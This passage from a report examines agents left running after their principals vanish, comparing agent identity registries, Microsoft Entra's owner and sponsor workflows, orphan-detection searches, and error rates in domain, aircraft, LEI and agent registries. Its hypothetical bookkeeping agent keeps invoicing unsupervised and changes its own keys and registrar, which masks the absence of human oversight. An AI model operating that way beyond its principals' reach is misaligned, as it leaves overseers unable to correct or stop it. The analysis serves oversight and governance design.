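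An earlier version from April, *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), allowed several operators to run registries with separate namespaces. Drake has since settled on a single registry, because with several, the same piece of hardware could get a separate identity in each. A single database would also help in searching for orphaned agents, since an investigator would have only one place to check.

Drake's registry departs from the idea of an accountable owner at the outset. Its first design principle is that "human operators are accommodated but not required". Enrolment has no web forms and no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and an agent could complete it alone. What the registrar verifies is a cryptographic key. Drake sorts keys into five tiers by how well hardware protects them:

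- In the two strongest tiers the key depends on a security chip or a physical token, and each such device can support only one identity. Creating a thousand identities would require a thousand devices.
- The two middle tiers cover protected keys whose numbers nobody can limit in this way, such as those that a cloud company creates for its virtual servers.
- In the lowest tier the agent has an ordinary software key and proves only that it holds it.

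A tier describes the evidence for an agent's key. It does not assess the agent's conduct or identify a responsible person. An agent in the top tier has proved that it controls a particular chip, but the machine may have gone two years without anyone looking at it.

The record is short and contains the identifier, the date of enrolment, the current registrar if there is one, the history of the agent's keys, and whether the agent is operational or decommissioned. It can also give the date of the last change to the keys, the registrar or certain locks. Drake forbids the registry from including the operator's contact information, along with capabilities, roles, reputation and anything else that may change. Registrars and other services may keep this information separately and link it to the identifier.

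The draft keeps contact details out of the permanent core record because they go out of date, invite spam and raise privacy problems. This separation keeps the core record accurate, since it contains little that could become wrong. However, anyone who wants to find a principal needs the separate records, and the draft does not require registrars to keep any.

The identifiers are deliberately meaningless. Each is the prefix "id-" followed by 20 consonants, which the registry operator draws at random from an alphabet of 19. Drake wants no identifier to look valuable, because people would otherwise register thousands of agents and keep the attractive names. There are 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, possible strings. If a billion agents were enrolled, someone would need tens of quadrillions of random guesses on average to hit one.

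That is deliberate, because Drake wants the list to be hard to enumerate. The client could look up an identifier on her invoice, but a charity or university searching the whole registry for orphaned agents would need the operator's master database.

### How the bookkeeping agent would fare

Suppose the partners had enrolled the agent in Drake's registry before they fell out. It runs on a rented virtual server, so it would probably belong to one of the weaker tiers. For each login, it would sign a challenge from its registrar and receive a token, which Drake suggests should last about five minutes.

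If the partners dissolve the company, the record doesn't change, because it never included the company. The agent still has its key and continues to obtain tokens. A client who looked up the agent would learn when it enrolled, that it was operational, and which registrar it used. Her only lead would be the registrar, which might know who the customer was, particularly if the firm had paid for a readable name, which Drake calls a handle and which registrars may sell. But the registrar might equally have dealt only with the agent.

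The agent could change its registrar, add a key or retire one without any person's involvement, because each operation requires only a signature from one of its current keys. The date of the last change therefore doesn't show that a person is maintaining the record, since the agent may have made the change itself. By contrast, the signed delegations that South and colleagues describe begin with a human's signature.

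Three years later the hosting company switches off the server. If the only key was on it, nobody can ever use the identity again. Drake intends this, because an attacker could exploit a procedure for replacing lost keys by claiming to have lost one. But nobody can then sign the declaration that the agent has ended operation, so the record will list the agent as operational indefinitely. The "operational" status therefore doesn't distinguish between an agent with an attentive owner, an orphan, and an agent that no longer exists.

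The registrar could tell a stopped agent from the other cases, because a stopped agent no longer requests tokens. The public record has no field for the time of an agent's last request. Adding one would be a modest change and would show which entries belong to running agents, though not which of those agents still have a principal. It would also reduce privacy, because anyone who knew an agent's identifier could see when the agent was active.

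### Sponsor hold and decommissioning

Drake's "sponsor" is the agent's current registrar, not a human who vouches for the agent. A sponsor hold is an optional lock against theft. While it is on, the registry rejects changes to the agent's keys, a move to another registrar, or decommissioning, unless the sponsor has approved that kind of change. The sponsor cannot start a change itself.

A hold therefore doesn't stop an agent from acting in the world, and the bookkeeping agent could send invoices with or without one. A hold could even make the agent harder to retire. If one of the partners remembered the agent and tried to decommission it with its key, the registrar would have to release the hold first. Drake limits this problem by requiring registrars to publish a maximum release time and forbidding them to make releasing a hold harder than placing one.

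The hold could help a searcher if the registrar uses call-backs to decide on a release. Registrars choose their own method, and Drake mentions call-backs as one option. A registrar that uses them needs a telephone number and has a reason to make sure it works. But it calls only when somebody asks for a change, and an orphaned agent that keeps doing its job might never prompt such a request.

Decommissioning is the only way to change an agent's state from operational, and it is permanent. It disables the agent's keys but leaves the record in place, and it must be signed with one of those keys. No registrar, registry operator or governance authority can do it instead. An executor with a death certificate would be as stuck as Hu and Fangting's heir. A partner who could still log in to the server could presumably use the agent's key, but this would end only the agent's registered identity. She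 would also have to shut down the program.

Drake defends the lack of what the draft calls an "identity kill switch" by separating identity from behaviour. The registry is meant to establish that the agent a service deals with today is the same one it dealt with last year. The service decides whether to trust that agent or keep serving it, so a mail service can still block the bookkeeping agent. A power to erase identities would also be a tempting target for governments and hackers.

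Drake's identifiers never pass to another agent, which also helps investigators because an old complaint would still lead to the right record. With domain names, a stranger can register one after it expires, and an earlier complaint may then point to someone who had nothing to do with it.

But the argument is stronger against erasing a record than against marking one. A registry could keep every identifier forever and still let an authority add "principal not found" to an entry, with a date and a way to appeal. Services could then decide how to respond to the mark. Drake rules out both erasing and marking by leaving the principal out of the record and allowing only the agent to declare that it has ended.

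Suspending a registrar might expose unattended agents by accident. If the governance authority does this, all the agents that use the registrar lose their supply of tokens. The authority is not allowed to move them to another registrar, so each agent has to choose one and sign the transfer. An agent whose principal is paying attention would presumably move within days. An orphan would be left without a registrar unless its software could arrange the transfer itself, and any service that required current tokens would then reject it. The identities still without a registrar would be a reasonable place for the registry operator to look for orphans, though some would belong to agents that had already stopped. The authority would not suspend a registrar just to find orphans, and because the design expects agents to look after themselves, orphans are more likely to move along with the rest.

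### Beyer's human anchor

Beyer's Internet-Draft, *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026), focuses on the person responsible for an agent, whom Drake leaves out. The draft appeared in April 2026 and expired on October 3. Beyer argues that existing identity systems authenticate software without recording which human authorized it, so agents can act, copy themselves and delegate tasks to other agents without a reliable trail back to the person responsible.

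Such an anchor would give the invoiced client much of what she wants, a durable and verifiable link from the agent to a human. If someone duplicated the bookkeeping agent, a system that tracked lineage could also connect the copy to the same partner. Beyer writes that nothing currently distinguishes authorized copies from unauthorized ones.

Beyer defines no protocol, however, so there is nothing to enrol in and no record to query. The draft doesn't discuss what should happen to an agent when the human at the root of its authority dies or vanishes. Beyer asks for a way to determine whether a chain of delegation "remains valid", which a designer could take to include checking that this person is still there. It could equally mean checking only signatures and expiry dates, and the bookkeeping agent might pass those checks for years.

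Beyer also argues that a model that preserves human authority must avoid global identifiers that would let companies track people from one context to another. Drake's scheme depends on a permanent global identifier for the agent, not the person. But if an agent works for a single person, its permanent number nearly identifies that person, and Drake's ban on contact details in the record would not prevent services from matching their records by that number. A registry that met Beyer's requirement might have to give each service a different identifier for the same agent and keep the links between them private. The client and the mail service could then no longer see that they were complaining about the same agent, and somebody with access to the links would have to tell them.

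### ERC-8004 and the wallet as owner

ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, gives every agent an owner in the form of a wallet address, a string of characters controlled by a cryptographic key. The proposal's identity registry issues a token for each agent, the same kind people use to trade digital art. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other agents and services can reach it. A second registry records feedback from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records the results of checks on its work.

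Anyone can register an agent, and nobody checks who they are. The registration file may include an email address, but the owner decides what goes into it. The wallet address is certain to be accurate but may be no help at all in finding a person. Some wallets are easy to connect to someone, for instance because an exchange has identified the customer who funded them, but some owners take care to prevent this.

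The token's owner can edit the entry or transfer it to another wallet. A transfer immediately changes the agent's owner on record. If the owner dies without passing on the key, the entry stays as it was and nobody can correct it. No registrar can suspend the entry. Hu and Fangting observe that nothing on a blockchain marks the loss of an owner, and this is true of this registry too.

Unlike Drake's registry, the blockchain lets outsiders go through the whole list of entries and measure how many are dead, because the entries are numbered consecutively and anyone can read them. Outsiders can also see when an owner's wallet last made a transaction. An agent that is still collecting feedback, but whose owner's wallet has made no transactions for two years, would be worth investigating. The inactivity would be only weak evidence that the owner is gone, because people change wallets. Recent transactions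 do not prove that the owner is still there either, since an agent that holds the wallet's key can make them itself, just as the bookkeeping agent keeps the firm's mail account active.

### Comparison of the schemes

The table leaves out Beyer's draft, which specifies no registry. Its information on the Chinese series comes from announcements by the industry ministry and the standards administration. The NIST column describes what an organization would do if it followed NIST's advice.

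| | GB/Z 185-2026 (China) | NIST project (United States) | Agent Identity Registry System, version 05 | ERC-8004 (Ethereum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it registers | Agents, each with its own identity code | An organization's agents, in its own systems; no public registry | Agents, each with a permanent identifier tied to a key | Agents, each with a token |
| Must the record name a person or organization? | Not stated | Agents should be traceable to whoever launched them | No; the central record may not include operator contact details | No; it gives a wallet address |
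| Does anyone verify contact details? | Not stated; the registrar verifies the agent | Left to the organization | No; the registrar verifies the agent's key | No |
| Possible status changes | Update, suspension, reactivation, revocation | Revocation of access | Decommissioning, with the agent's own key; no administrative revocation | The owner can edit or transfer the entry |
| If the principal falls silent | No announced rule; a registrar could in principle suspend the agent | Temporary access should lapse unless somebody or something renews it | Nothing; the agent remains operational on record | Nothing; the entry stays as it was |
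| Legal force in late 2026 | Guidance; the identity-code standards are due to become mandatory after pilots | Voluntary guidance, still in development | None; an individual draft without IETF endorsement | None; a technical convention that developers may adopt |

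## How company directories find agents whose owner has left

A company's administrator can already find agents whose owner has left by comparing two lists that the company keeps. One shows its agents and the person accountable for each. The other shows its employees, and the company updates it when someone leaves. The public registries have no equivalent of the employee list.

Most agents found this way are only mildly orphaned, because the employer still exists and has lost only the person who knew what the agent was for. But the method does use agents' records to find agents that nobody is looking after, and companies can already buy software that does this.

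The main example here is Microsoft's Entra, a directory where a company keeps its employees' accounts and decides what each account may open. Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in the same directory.

### Owners and sponsors

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between an owner and a sponsor. The owner is a technical administrator, typically a developer, who can change the agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor, a person or group of people, answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. (In Drake's registry, "sponsor" means a registrar.) An agent can also have a manager, who can request access on its behalf but can't change or delete it.

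Every new agent identity must have a sponsor, while owners are optional. Someone who creates an agent without naming a sponsor becomes its sponsor, so by default the record identifies whoever launched the agent, as NIST's tenets recommend. A program that creates an agent must name a sponsor.

This guarantees a name on the first day, but the name may not lead to an employee. An agent's owner can be another piece of software, which doesn't leave the company but can't answer questions either. A sponsor can be a group, and the group may still exist after all its members have left. An administrator would have to check each member to find out that the agent is orphaned.

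Owners and sponsors can both disable an agent. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that this blocks the agent's access and stops Entra from issuing tokens to it. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) reports that Microsoft corrected its documentation in September 2026 to say that sponsors cannot re-enable an agent they have disabled. They have to ask an owner or an administrator, and the agent may not have an owner. A sponsor who has just inherited an unfamiliar agent therefore has some reason to leave it running.

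### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to an agent when its sponsor leaves the company. *Manage agent identities* describes an automatic transfer of sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. In *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, the transfer is a task within a workflow for employees who move or leave. The task finds every agent identity the person sponsors and replaces that person with their manager as a sponsor. It works only if the directory lists a manager for the person. Microsoft also offers tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors, and an administrator has to add each of these tasks to a workflow.

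Simform, a firm that sells help with Microsoft's agents, thinks the transfer happens only if somebody has set up the workflow. Its example is a finance manager who builds an account-reconciliation agent in March and resigns in September. If nobody set up the workflow, or if her manager field has been blank since her department head left in June, the agent keeps running under her name. Simform adds that Microsoft documents no fallback for a person without a recorded manager.

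Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* supports the other reading, in which sponsorship passes to the manager automatically. The result isn't much better, because without the workflow nobody tells the manager. Microsoft calls this "orphaned accountability".

Comparing the two lists will find the agent if the transfer never happened, because the record still lists the finance manager, whose account the company has disabled. If the transfer happened silently, the record lists a current employee who has never heard of the agent, and the comparison won't flag it.

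### Comparing the lists step by step

A list of ten security risks that Microsoft (2026) published in February ends with orphaned agents. The list is about Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents, and it recommends a ready-made search for orphans, *AI Agents - Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners*. The original is in the public code repository for Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product. It is only about ten lines long and works like this:

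1. Take the table of accounts and list the sign-in names of all the enabled ones.
2. Take the inventory of agents, leaving out those recorded through Agent 365, a newer Microsoft product for managing agents.
3. Keep only the most recent row for each agent.
4. Remove agents that somebody has deleted.
5. Remove every agent whose owner is on the list from step 1.
6. Show the remaining agents, with each one's creator and recorded owner.

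The administrator then finds each remaining agent a new owner or retires it. The finance manager's agent would be one of these if her employer disabled her account when she left, because her name would be missing from the list in step 1 and step 5 would not remove her agent.

The search looks for people who are still at the company and treats everyone else as gone. This is sensible because it covers both disabled and deleted accounts, and nobody has to keep a separate list of departures.

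The search can still mislabel an agent that has two owners. Microsoft describes the owner field as text that contains the sign-in names of all an agent's owners. Step 5 compares the whole text with one name at a time, so the agent would probably match nobody and appear as an orphan even if both owners still worked at the company.

The search could also miss an orphaned agent, and that error would be harder to notice. It takes the latest row for each agent but not for each account. If the table still has an old row from when the finance manager's account was enabled, the search will count her as present and miss her agent.

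Zulliger (2026) published a similar search in July that handles an agent's owners separately. It uses a new inventory table, which Microsoft says replaces the one in the original search. The old table also depended on connections to other Microsoft products. In a company that had not set them up, the original search would return no orphans, and an administrator could easily conclude, wrongly, that there were none.

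### The dashboard and the bulk rule

Administrators who don't want to write searches can use a dashboard. A card on it shows how many agents have no owner, and a button opens the list. Microsoft lets only two kinds of administrator assign new owners from there. According to Microsoft, an administrator can also block the agent or delete it along with its files.

It isn't entirely clear which agents the card counts. A 2025 Microsoft notice, *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls*, defined ownerless agents as those "created by users who have left the organization". The current page refers to agents without an assigned owner. Read literally, that would exclude the finance manager's agent, which still has an assigned owner even though that person has left.

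Microsoft provides a rule that reassigns ownerless agents in bulk to their previous owners' managers. It applies to agents made with Agent Builder, a tool within Microsoft 365 Copilot. Pentyala (2026), who writes a technical blog about Microsoft products, demonstrates the rule on his own system, which has eight ownerless agents. The administrator selects the agents and clicks "Run", and each agent's record then shows the manager as its owner. If the previous owner has no manager on file, the rule cannot reassign the agent.

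Agents made with Agent Builder don't have Entra Agent IDs, according to Simform. The rule still works for them because the inventory has its own record of each agent and the account behind it. To find these orphans, a company needs a record that links each agent to someone's account, and a current list of accounts. It doesn't need signed credentials, though they may be valuable for other reasons.

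### Five ways for an agent to lose its owner

*Control 3.6*, part of a public framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, defines orphaning more broadly than Microsoft's dashboard does. It treats five conditions as orphaning, and a firm can detect only one of them from the agent's record alone.

| Condition | Does the agent's record reveal it? | What else the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
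| Nobody is assigned as owner | Yes, the field is blank | Nothing |
| The owner or sponsor has left | No | Account status, or a leaving date from personnel records |
| The person who built the agent has left | No | The status of the builder's account |
| Somebody has deleted the environment (the workspace the agent belongs to) | No | The platform's log of deletions |
| Nobody has used the agent for a long time | No | Usage records |

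A blank field is easy to find but is weak evidence that an agent is orphaned, since the person who built it may still use it every day and have skipped a form. The departures in the second and third rows are closer to the orphan problem, and detecting either one requires information about people.

Agents often meet the last two conditions for reasons other than a departed owner. An agent without an environment has probably stopped, and an agent that nobody has used for three months may have an attentive owner who needs it once a year. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* describes a Microsoft policy, still in preview, that notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The bookkeeping agent sends invoices every month, so it would never trigger the first notice.

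Comparing the inventory with the staff list can't find unlisted agents, which the framework calls "shadow agents" and treats separately.

For some customers the framework recommends doing the whole comparison by hand. As of April 2026, Microsoft had not announced the automated tools for its US government clouds, so financial firms there are to check their agent registry every quarter against three sources:

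- the personnel department's list of everyone who left in the previous 90 days
- the directory's list of disabled accounts
- the platform's records of who built each agent and who owns each environment

Two officers then sign a worksheet that shows what the firm did with each agent it found. The list goes back only 90 days, so if the firm runs a check a month late, people who left just after the previous check will have dropped off the list, though their disabled accounts should still show that they have left. Even if every check is on time, an agent could go almost three months without an owner before anyone noticed.

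### How common ownerless agents are

Reliable figures on how many company agents have no owner are hard to find. In an SC Media article, Manish Acharya of Saviynt says that companies "typically" skip naming an accountable owner. He may be right, but he gives no percentage or sample, so his remark can't be used to estimate the share of agents without an owner. Saviynt also sells software for managing identities, including those of agents, so he has a commercial interest in the problem and probably talks mostly to companies that have it.

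Pentyala's figure of eight agents is an actual count, but it comes from one system he uses for a demonstration, and he doesn't give the total number of agents there. Simform, citing a Microsoft earnings call, reports that companies had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365 two months after its launch. That figure indicates the scale but not the share of agents without owners.

Microsoft could probably work out the share of agents without an owner, since its dashboard already counts them for each customer. But Microsoft also sells tools to fix the problem, so an independent count would be more convincing. Any count would have to decide how to treat agents whose listed owner doesn't know about them. The simplest way to identify these would be to ask the owners of a sample of agents what their agents do.

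### Reassignment on paper

If the company has set up the workflow properly, the finance manager's agent passes to her boss, who gets an email about it. Microsoft's sample text says that she has moved and that the boss has "taken over their agent ID sponsorships". It doesn't list the agents or explain what they do, though an administrator can rewrite it. The boss may not know how the agent reconciles the accounts or why it is still running, even though the company's records show that it has a new sponsor.

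Repeated transfers also move agents up the hierarchy. For example, a director might have ten managers, each with ten staff who sponsor five agents apiece. If all the staff leave and nobody retires any agents, each manager ends up sponsoring 50. If the managers then leave too, the director sponsors all 500. Few companies would let it get that far, but Microsoft's documentation gives a limit of 100 sponsors per agent and mentions no limit on agents per sponsor.

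Microsoft doesn't automatically make an administrator who creates an agent its sponsor, because it doesn't want to burden administrators with responsibility for individual agents. But an administrator who wants to clear the list of ownerless agents before an audit could still name the same person for every agent on it, and a program that creates agents could do the same for each one it creates.

A sponsor who knows nothing about an agent is still better than none, because someone who receives a complaint can call a person who is allowed to disable the agent. But that sponsor can't judge whether the company still needs the agent, which is supposed to be the sponsor's job. *Control 3.6* asks the new owner to certify that the business need continues. This gives them a reason to find out what the agent does before they sign, although they could sign without doing so.

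Asking people regularly whether they still use their agents would help more. In May 2026, a customer asked on a Microsoft community page posted by Emily Perina whether there was any way to make people confirm this periodically. A Microsoft employee replied that companies could require such reviews, but that they were "handled manually" for now. Daily.Entra.News has since reported a preview feature with periodic reconfirmation, minimum numbers of sponsors, and automatic enforcement after a grace period.

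With that feature, an agent whose sponsor never responds could eventually stop without anyone finding it first. But the director with 500 agents might confirm them all in one afternoon without reading the list. A company could watch for this by counting the agents under each name and checking whether sponsors who inherited agents have changed or retired any since taking them over.

### Why strangers cannot use the same method

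The comparison works because an employer can assume that anyone without an enabled account has left. Employers have good reason to keep their account lists current, since an ex-employee with a working account is a security risk whether or not they ever had an agent. On the open internet, nobody has a list of everyone who might own an agent. If the bookkeeping firm's client can't find an owner's name on some list of people, she can't conclude that the owner is gone, because most living people aren't on that list either.

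Within a company, the same sign-in name appears in the staff directory and the agent records, so a computer can match them exactly. Someone outside the company might have only a common surname, or a wallet address with no name attached. They would also need positive evidence that the owner had died or the company had closed. Many different authorities hold those records, which don't use the account names found in agent records.

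A company's directory can miss a sponsor's departure when the sponsor works for another company. Entra allows a guest user, such as an outside consultant, to sponsor an agent. When the consultant leaves their firm, the firm updates its own staff list, but the client's directory may still show an enabled guest account. The client's search then counts the consultant as present. To discover the mistake, the client has to ask the consultant's firm, or ask the consultant to reconfirm and get no reply.

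An employer can also act on fairly weak evidence, because its mistakes are easy to reverse. If an administrator disables an agent that somebody was using, a colleague complains and the administrator turns it back on. A stranger who suspects that an agent is orphaned usually can't turn it off or back on, and the people who depend on the agent may not know whom to complain to.

A company directory cannot show that the company itself has closed. If the two bookkeeping partners had listed their agent in Entra with one of them as sponsor, nobody would have disabled her account after they dissolved the firm, because disabling accounts had been the partners' job. Nobody would have been left to search the directory either, and any search made while it was still online would have found an agent with an enabled sponsor.

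## What existing registers show about records going stale

A public register mostly depends on people to report their own changes, and many never do, whereas an employer has its own reasons to keep its staff list current. No public agent registry is old enough to show how quickly its records go out of date, but registers of domain names, aircraft and companies are, and there are published error rates for all three. The rates aren't directly comparable because each measures a different kind of failure.

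### Domain names

Anyone who registers a domain name must provide contact details. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, used to test a sample of these records about every six months. The last test seems to be the one in ICANN's *WHOIS Accuracy Reporting System (ARS) Phase 2 Cycle 6 Report* (2018), with data from January 2018. ICANN drew 12,000 records from about 185 million domains with generic endings such as .com.

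It tested whether contact details were well formed, for example whether an email address contained an @ symbol, and whether they worked. ICANN (2023) explains the second test as whether the email goes through, the phone rings and the mail arrives. Each record has three contacts (the registrant, an administrator and a technical contact), and the table gives the share of records in which all three passed.

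| Contact detail | Well formed | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Telephone number | 92.1% | 59.9% |
| Postal address | 88.3% | 98.9% |
| All of them | 82.2% | 55.5% |

At least a quarter of the records therefore looked right but contained something that didn't work. Postal addresses were more likely to work than to look right, presumably because a letter can arrive without a postcode.

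Not all of these failures are records that went stale. About 17% of the phone entries in the sample were disconnected numbers, which had presumably worked once. Another 25% were invalid numbers, which may have been wrong from the start. The share of working phone numbers had also dropped quickly, from 72% in ICANN's December 2016 report, as relayed by Domain Mondo (2016). ICANN suspected that some people had altered or removed their numbers because the GDPR, a European privacy law, was about to take effect.

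Failed email addresses give a better hint of decay. Among domains old enough to be exempt from ICANN's stricter 2013 rules, 10.5% of records had an email address that failed, compared with 6.1% among newer domains. The older addresses had more time to stop working, but the newer ones also faced stricter rules, and the study can't separate the two effects.

ICANN found that 98% of records had at least one working email address or phone number, and concluded that nearly all records could be used to establish immediate contact. But neither the email test nor the phone test checked who was at the other end. The bookkeeping firm's billing mailbox, which the agent answers, would pass the email test. Similarly, a letter to the firm's old office would reach whoever rents it now. So at most 98% of records lead to the registrant by email or phone, and ICANN's tests can't show how much lower the true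 share is.

More recently, Registry Services' *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* counted 157 public submissions about inaccurate records for .us domains in that year. This count doesn't give an error rate, because it depends on how many people checked the records and reported problems.

### Aircraft

*IDs for AI Systems* compares agent IDs to the tail numbers on aircraft. In the United States, a tail number is linked to an owner's name and address in a registry that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintains. The FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010) estimated that 36.5% of the registry's records, covering 132,100 aircraft, were inaccurate.

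This figure appears to be a count of records that the FAA had already marked as questionable, for instance because its mail had come back. The agency didn't get the figure by contacting a sample of owners, so it would leave out errors that nobody had noticed.

Aircraft owners had a legal duty to report a sale, a death, a scrapped aircraft or a new address, but many hadn't. From 1970 to 1978 the FAA required every owner to file an annual report, and from 1980 it required one after three years without certain other registration activity. Many report forms came back as undeliverable or were never returned. The FAA had no effective way to deal with those, so it eventually told owners that they didn't need to return the form if nothing had changed. After that, an unreturned form could mean that nothing had changed or that the owner had died.

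About 17,000 aircraft had been in a "sale reported" status for more than six months, meaning that the seller had told the FAA about the sale but no buyer had registered the aircraft. The FAA knew that the owner listed in the registry was wrong but didn't know who the current owner was.

From October 2010 the FAA made every registration expire unless the owner renewed it, and it expected at least 100,000 aircraft not to re-register. In November 2013, about six weeks before the process ended, aviation forum member rwanttaja (2013) counted 72,888 cancellations in the FAA's data, almost 20% of the fleet. Some of those aircraft would have left the register anyway. If the FAA's estimate was right, at least 59,000 of the bad records stayed on the register, presumably because the owners responded and corrected them. That would mean a large share of the people behind the bad records could be reached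 once they had a reason to answer.

An aircraft may still be in use even after its registration is cancelled. The FAA blocks reuse of a cancelled tail number for five years, partly because many of these aircraft have owners who have lost contact with the registry, and the aircraft may still be flying.

The 2010 rule also contains the only estimates here of how errors grow with time. The FAA projected the error rate for three possible renewal periods:

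| Renewal period | Projected share of inaccurate records | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.7% | 18,800 |
| 5 years | 12.5% | 37,600 |
| 7 years | 21.7% | 68,900 |

If renewals fall evenly through the period, the average record is half a period old. Dividing the projected error by that age gives 3.8% of records going wrong per year under three-year renewal (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and 6.2% under seven-year renewal (21.7 ÷ 3.5). These rates differ, so the FAA must have assumed something more complicated than a constant rate. Still, its figures roughly imply that one owner record in twenty goes wrong each year.

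The FAA chose a three-year registration period as the best balance of cost and accuracy, but Congress later told it to allow seven years for noncommercial private aircraft. The FAA couldn't tell from its records which aircraft those were, so the FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) extended the period to seven years for everyone from January 2023. The extension also applied to certificates that were already valid, the earliest of which expire in 2026, so for about three years almost no owner had to confirm anything on a schedule. The error rate for the seven-year period doesn't seem to have been measured yet, so the nearest substitute is the old projection of 21.7%.

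The 2022 rule does let the FAA demand a new registration form when it finds an error in a record, which it could not do before. Until then, the FAA had struggled to correct errors it already knew about.

Renewal also doesn't guarantee that the record names the right person. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not check re-registrations against the original records, according to the aviation news service AIN (2013). About 5,600 aircraft that trusts held for foreign owners, 54% of all such aircraft, had incomplete registrations, and the FAA couldn't tell foreign authorities who was behind them. In 2020 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the FAA still relied mostly on owners' own statements that they were eligible and did not verify key information, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

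### Legal entities

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company, fund or other organization in financial transactions. The holder is supposed to renew it every year, and the issuer then rechecks the organization's details. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, publishes the results every quarter, so these figures are much more recent than those for domains or aircraft.

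About 62% of the roughly 3.1 million active LEIs were in good standing at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). The other 38%, nearly 1.2 million, were overdue for renewal. An article from around 2018 in A-Team Insight, a trade publication, put the overdue share at 26%.

Many of these 1.2 million companies still exist. The non-renewal rate for China was 97.8%, and China's companies have plainly not disappeared. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculated from GLEIF's April 2026 data that among organizations listed as operating, 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed. The share was 15% in India, where the central bank ties the codes to companies' banking obligations. A-Team Insight explains that European trading rules required financial firms to renew their LEIs but didn't require many of the companies they dealt with to do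 so. A company might get a code for one transaction and never need it again.

The system has a separate status, "retired", for organizations that have ceased to operate. But somebody has to find out that an organization has closed before its LEI can be retired, and the regular time to check is the yearly renewal. Once an LEI lapses, its record may still describe the company as active years after the company dissolved. So both the lapse and the word "active" in a lapsed record are weak evidence of whether the company has closed.

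GLEIF also reports that issuers had fully corroborated the names and addresses in 87.9% of records against public sources. Since 38% of records had lapsed, more than a fifth must have been both fully corroborated and lapsed. Issuers once checked these records thoroughly, but nobody has repeated the check on time.

GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gives the data an average score of 99.99 for August, so a lapse evidently doesn't count as a serious error in that score. The report also says that about 80% of users' challenges to records that month led to a change. People probably challenge records they already believe are wrong, so that figure isn't the error rate for the whole register.

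If the bookkeeping firm had an LEI, the LEI would lapse within a year of the dissolution, and the firm would then look the same in the register as more than a million others with lapsed LEIs.

### Agent registries

Researchers started measuring registries of agents and their tools in 2025. They have found many bad records, but most are for agents that may never have run.

The largest study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), covers ERC-8004, the Ethereum-based registry. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. They checked whether each agent's token linked to a registration file, whether the file could be retrieved, whether it followed the standard, and whether it declared a service where others could reach the agent.

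| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 7% of registrations across the three chains passed every check. Even that figure overstates the share with a working service, because an owner can declare a service that no longer responds or never did.

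Most of these records haven't gone stale. On Ethereum, 92% of the agents that got their link after registration got it within a day, so an agent without one by then will probably never have one. Xiong and colleagues describe most entries as placeholders, and nearly half the agents on Ethereum were registered in batch transactions of up to 182 agents each. Many entries are also near copies of each other. The 98,702 agents with a usable description had only 14,530 distinct texts among them, and the 50 most common texts covered 77% of these agents.

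*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways people inflate the count of registered agents: some wallets each register dozens of agents, and large numbers of wallets register one agent each, perhaps to collect free tokens. An outsider who searched for orphaned agents by looking for inactive owner wallets would find many of these throwaway wallets, most with no running agent behind them.

Public directories of the tool servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) offer a second comparison. Like agents, these servers are easy to set up and forget. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries from several directories and classified only 49.1% as valid. The rest were abandoned, were placeholders or were unusable for other reasons.

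*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports a later test of connections to 179 servers. These were 150 servers from the commercial directory Smithery, split equally among high, middling and low popularity, and all 29 remote servers in the official registry. Only 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. The sample is small, and the test counts a server that was briefly down the same as one that is gone for good.

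*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 servers at random and tried each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. The most common reason for excluding a server was that it never started, nearly three times as common as needing credentials. The paper also cites Bharti, who followed 19,099 registry entries for 88.6 days and found that only 8.6% changed their descriptions. An old "last updated" date is therefore normal in such a registry and is little help in judging whether anyone maintains the server.

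Servers can also disappear faster than a register could be updated. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 servers on the open internet, and about three days later 193 of them (41.6%) were unreachable. Many seem to have been temporary deployments on shared hosting.

None of these studies appears to have tested whether the owner of a listed agent or server responds when contacted. They report dead links and dead servers, which are close to the opposite of the orphan problem, because the owner of a dead server may well be alive and have switched it off. An orphaned agent is still running, so a study that counted only failed connections would record it as healthy.

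### Lapsed records and vanished principals

A bad record and a missing principal overlap less than one might expect. All four combinations occur:

| | Principal still there | Principal gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Record looks current** | A company that renewed its LEI last month | The bookkeeping firm, soon after it dissolves |
| **Record lapsed or contact details dead** | An American company that no longer needs an LEI; a buyer who flies an aircraft without registering it | An aircraft owner who died years ago and whose mail comes back |

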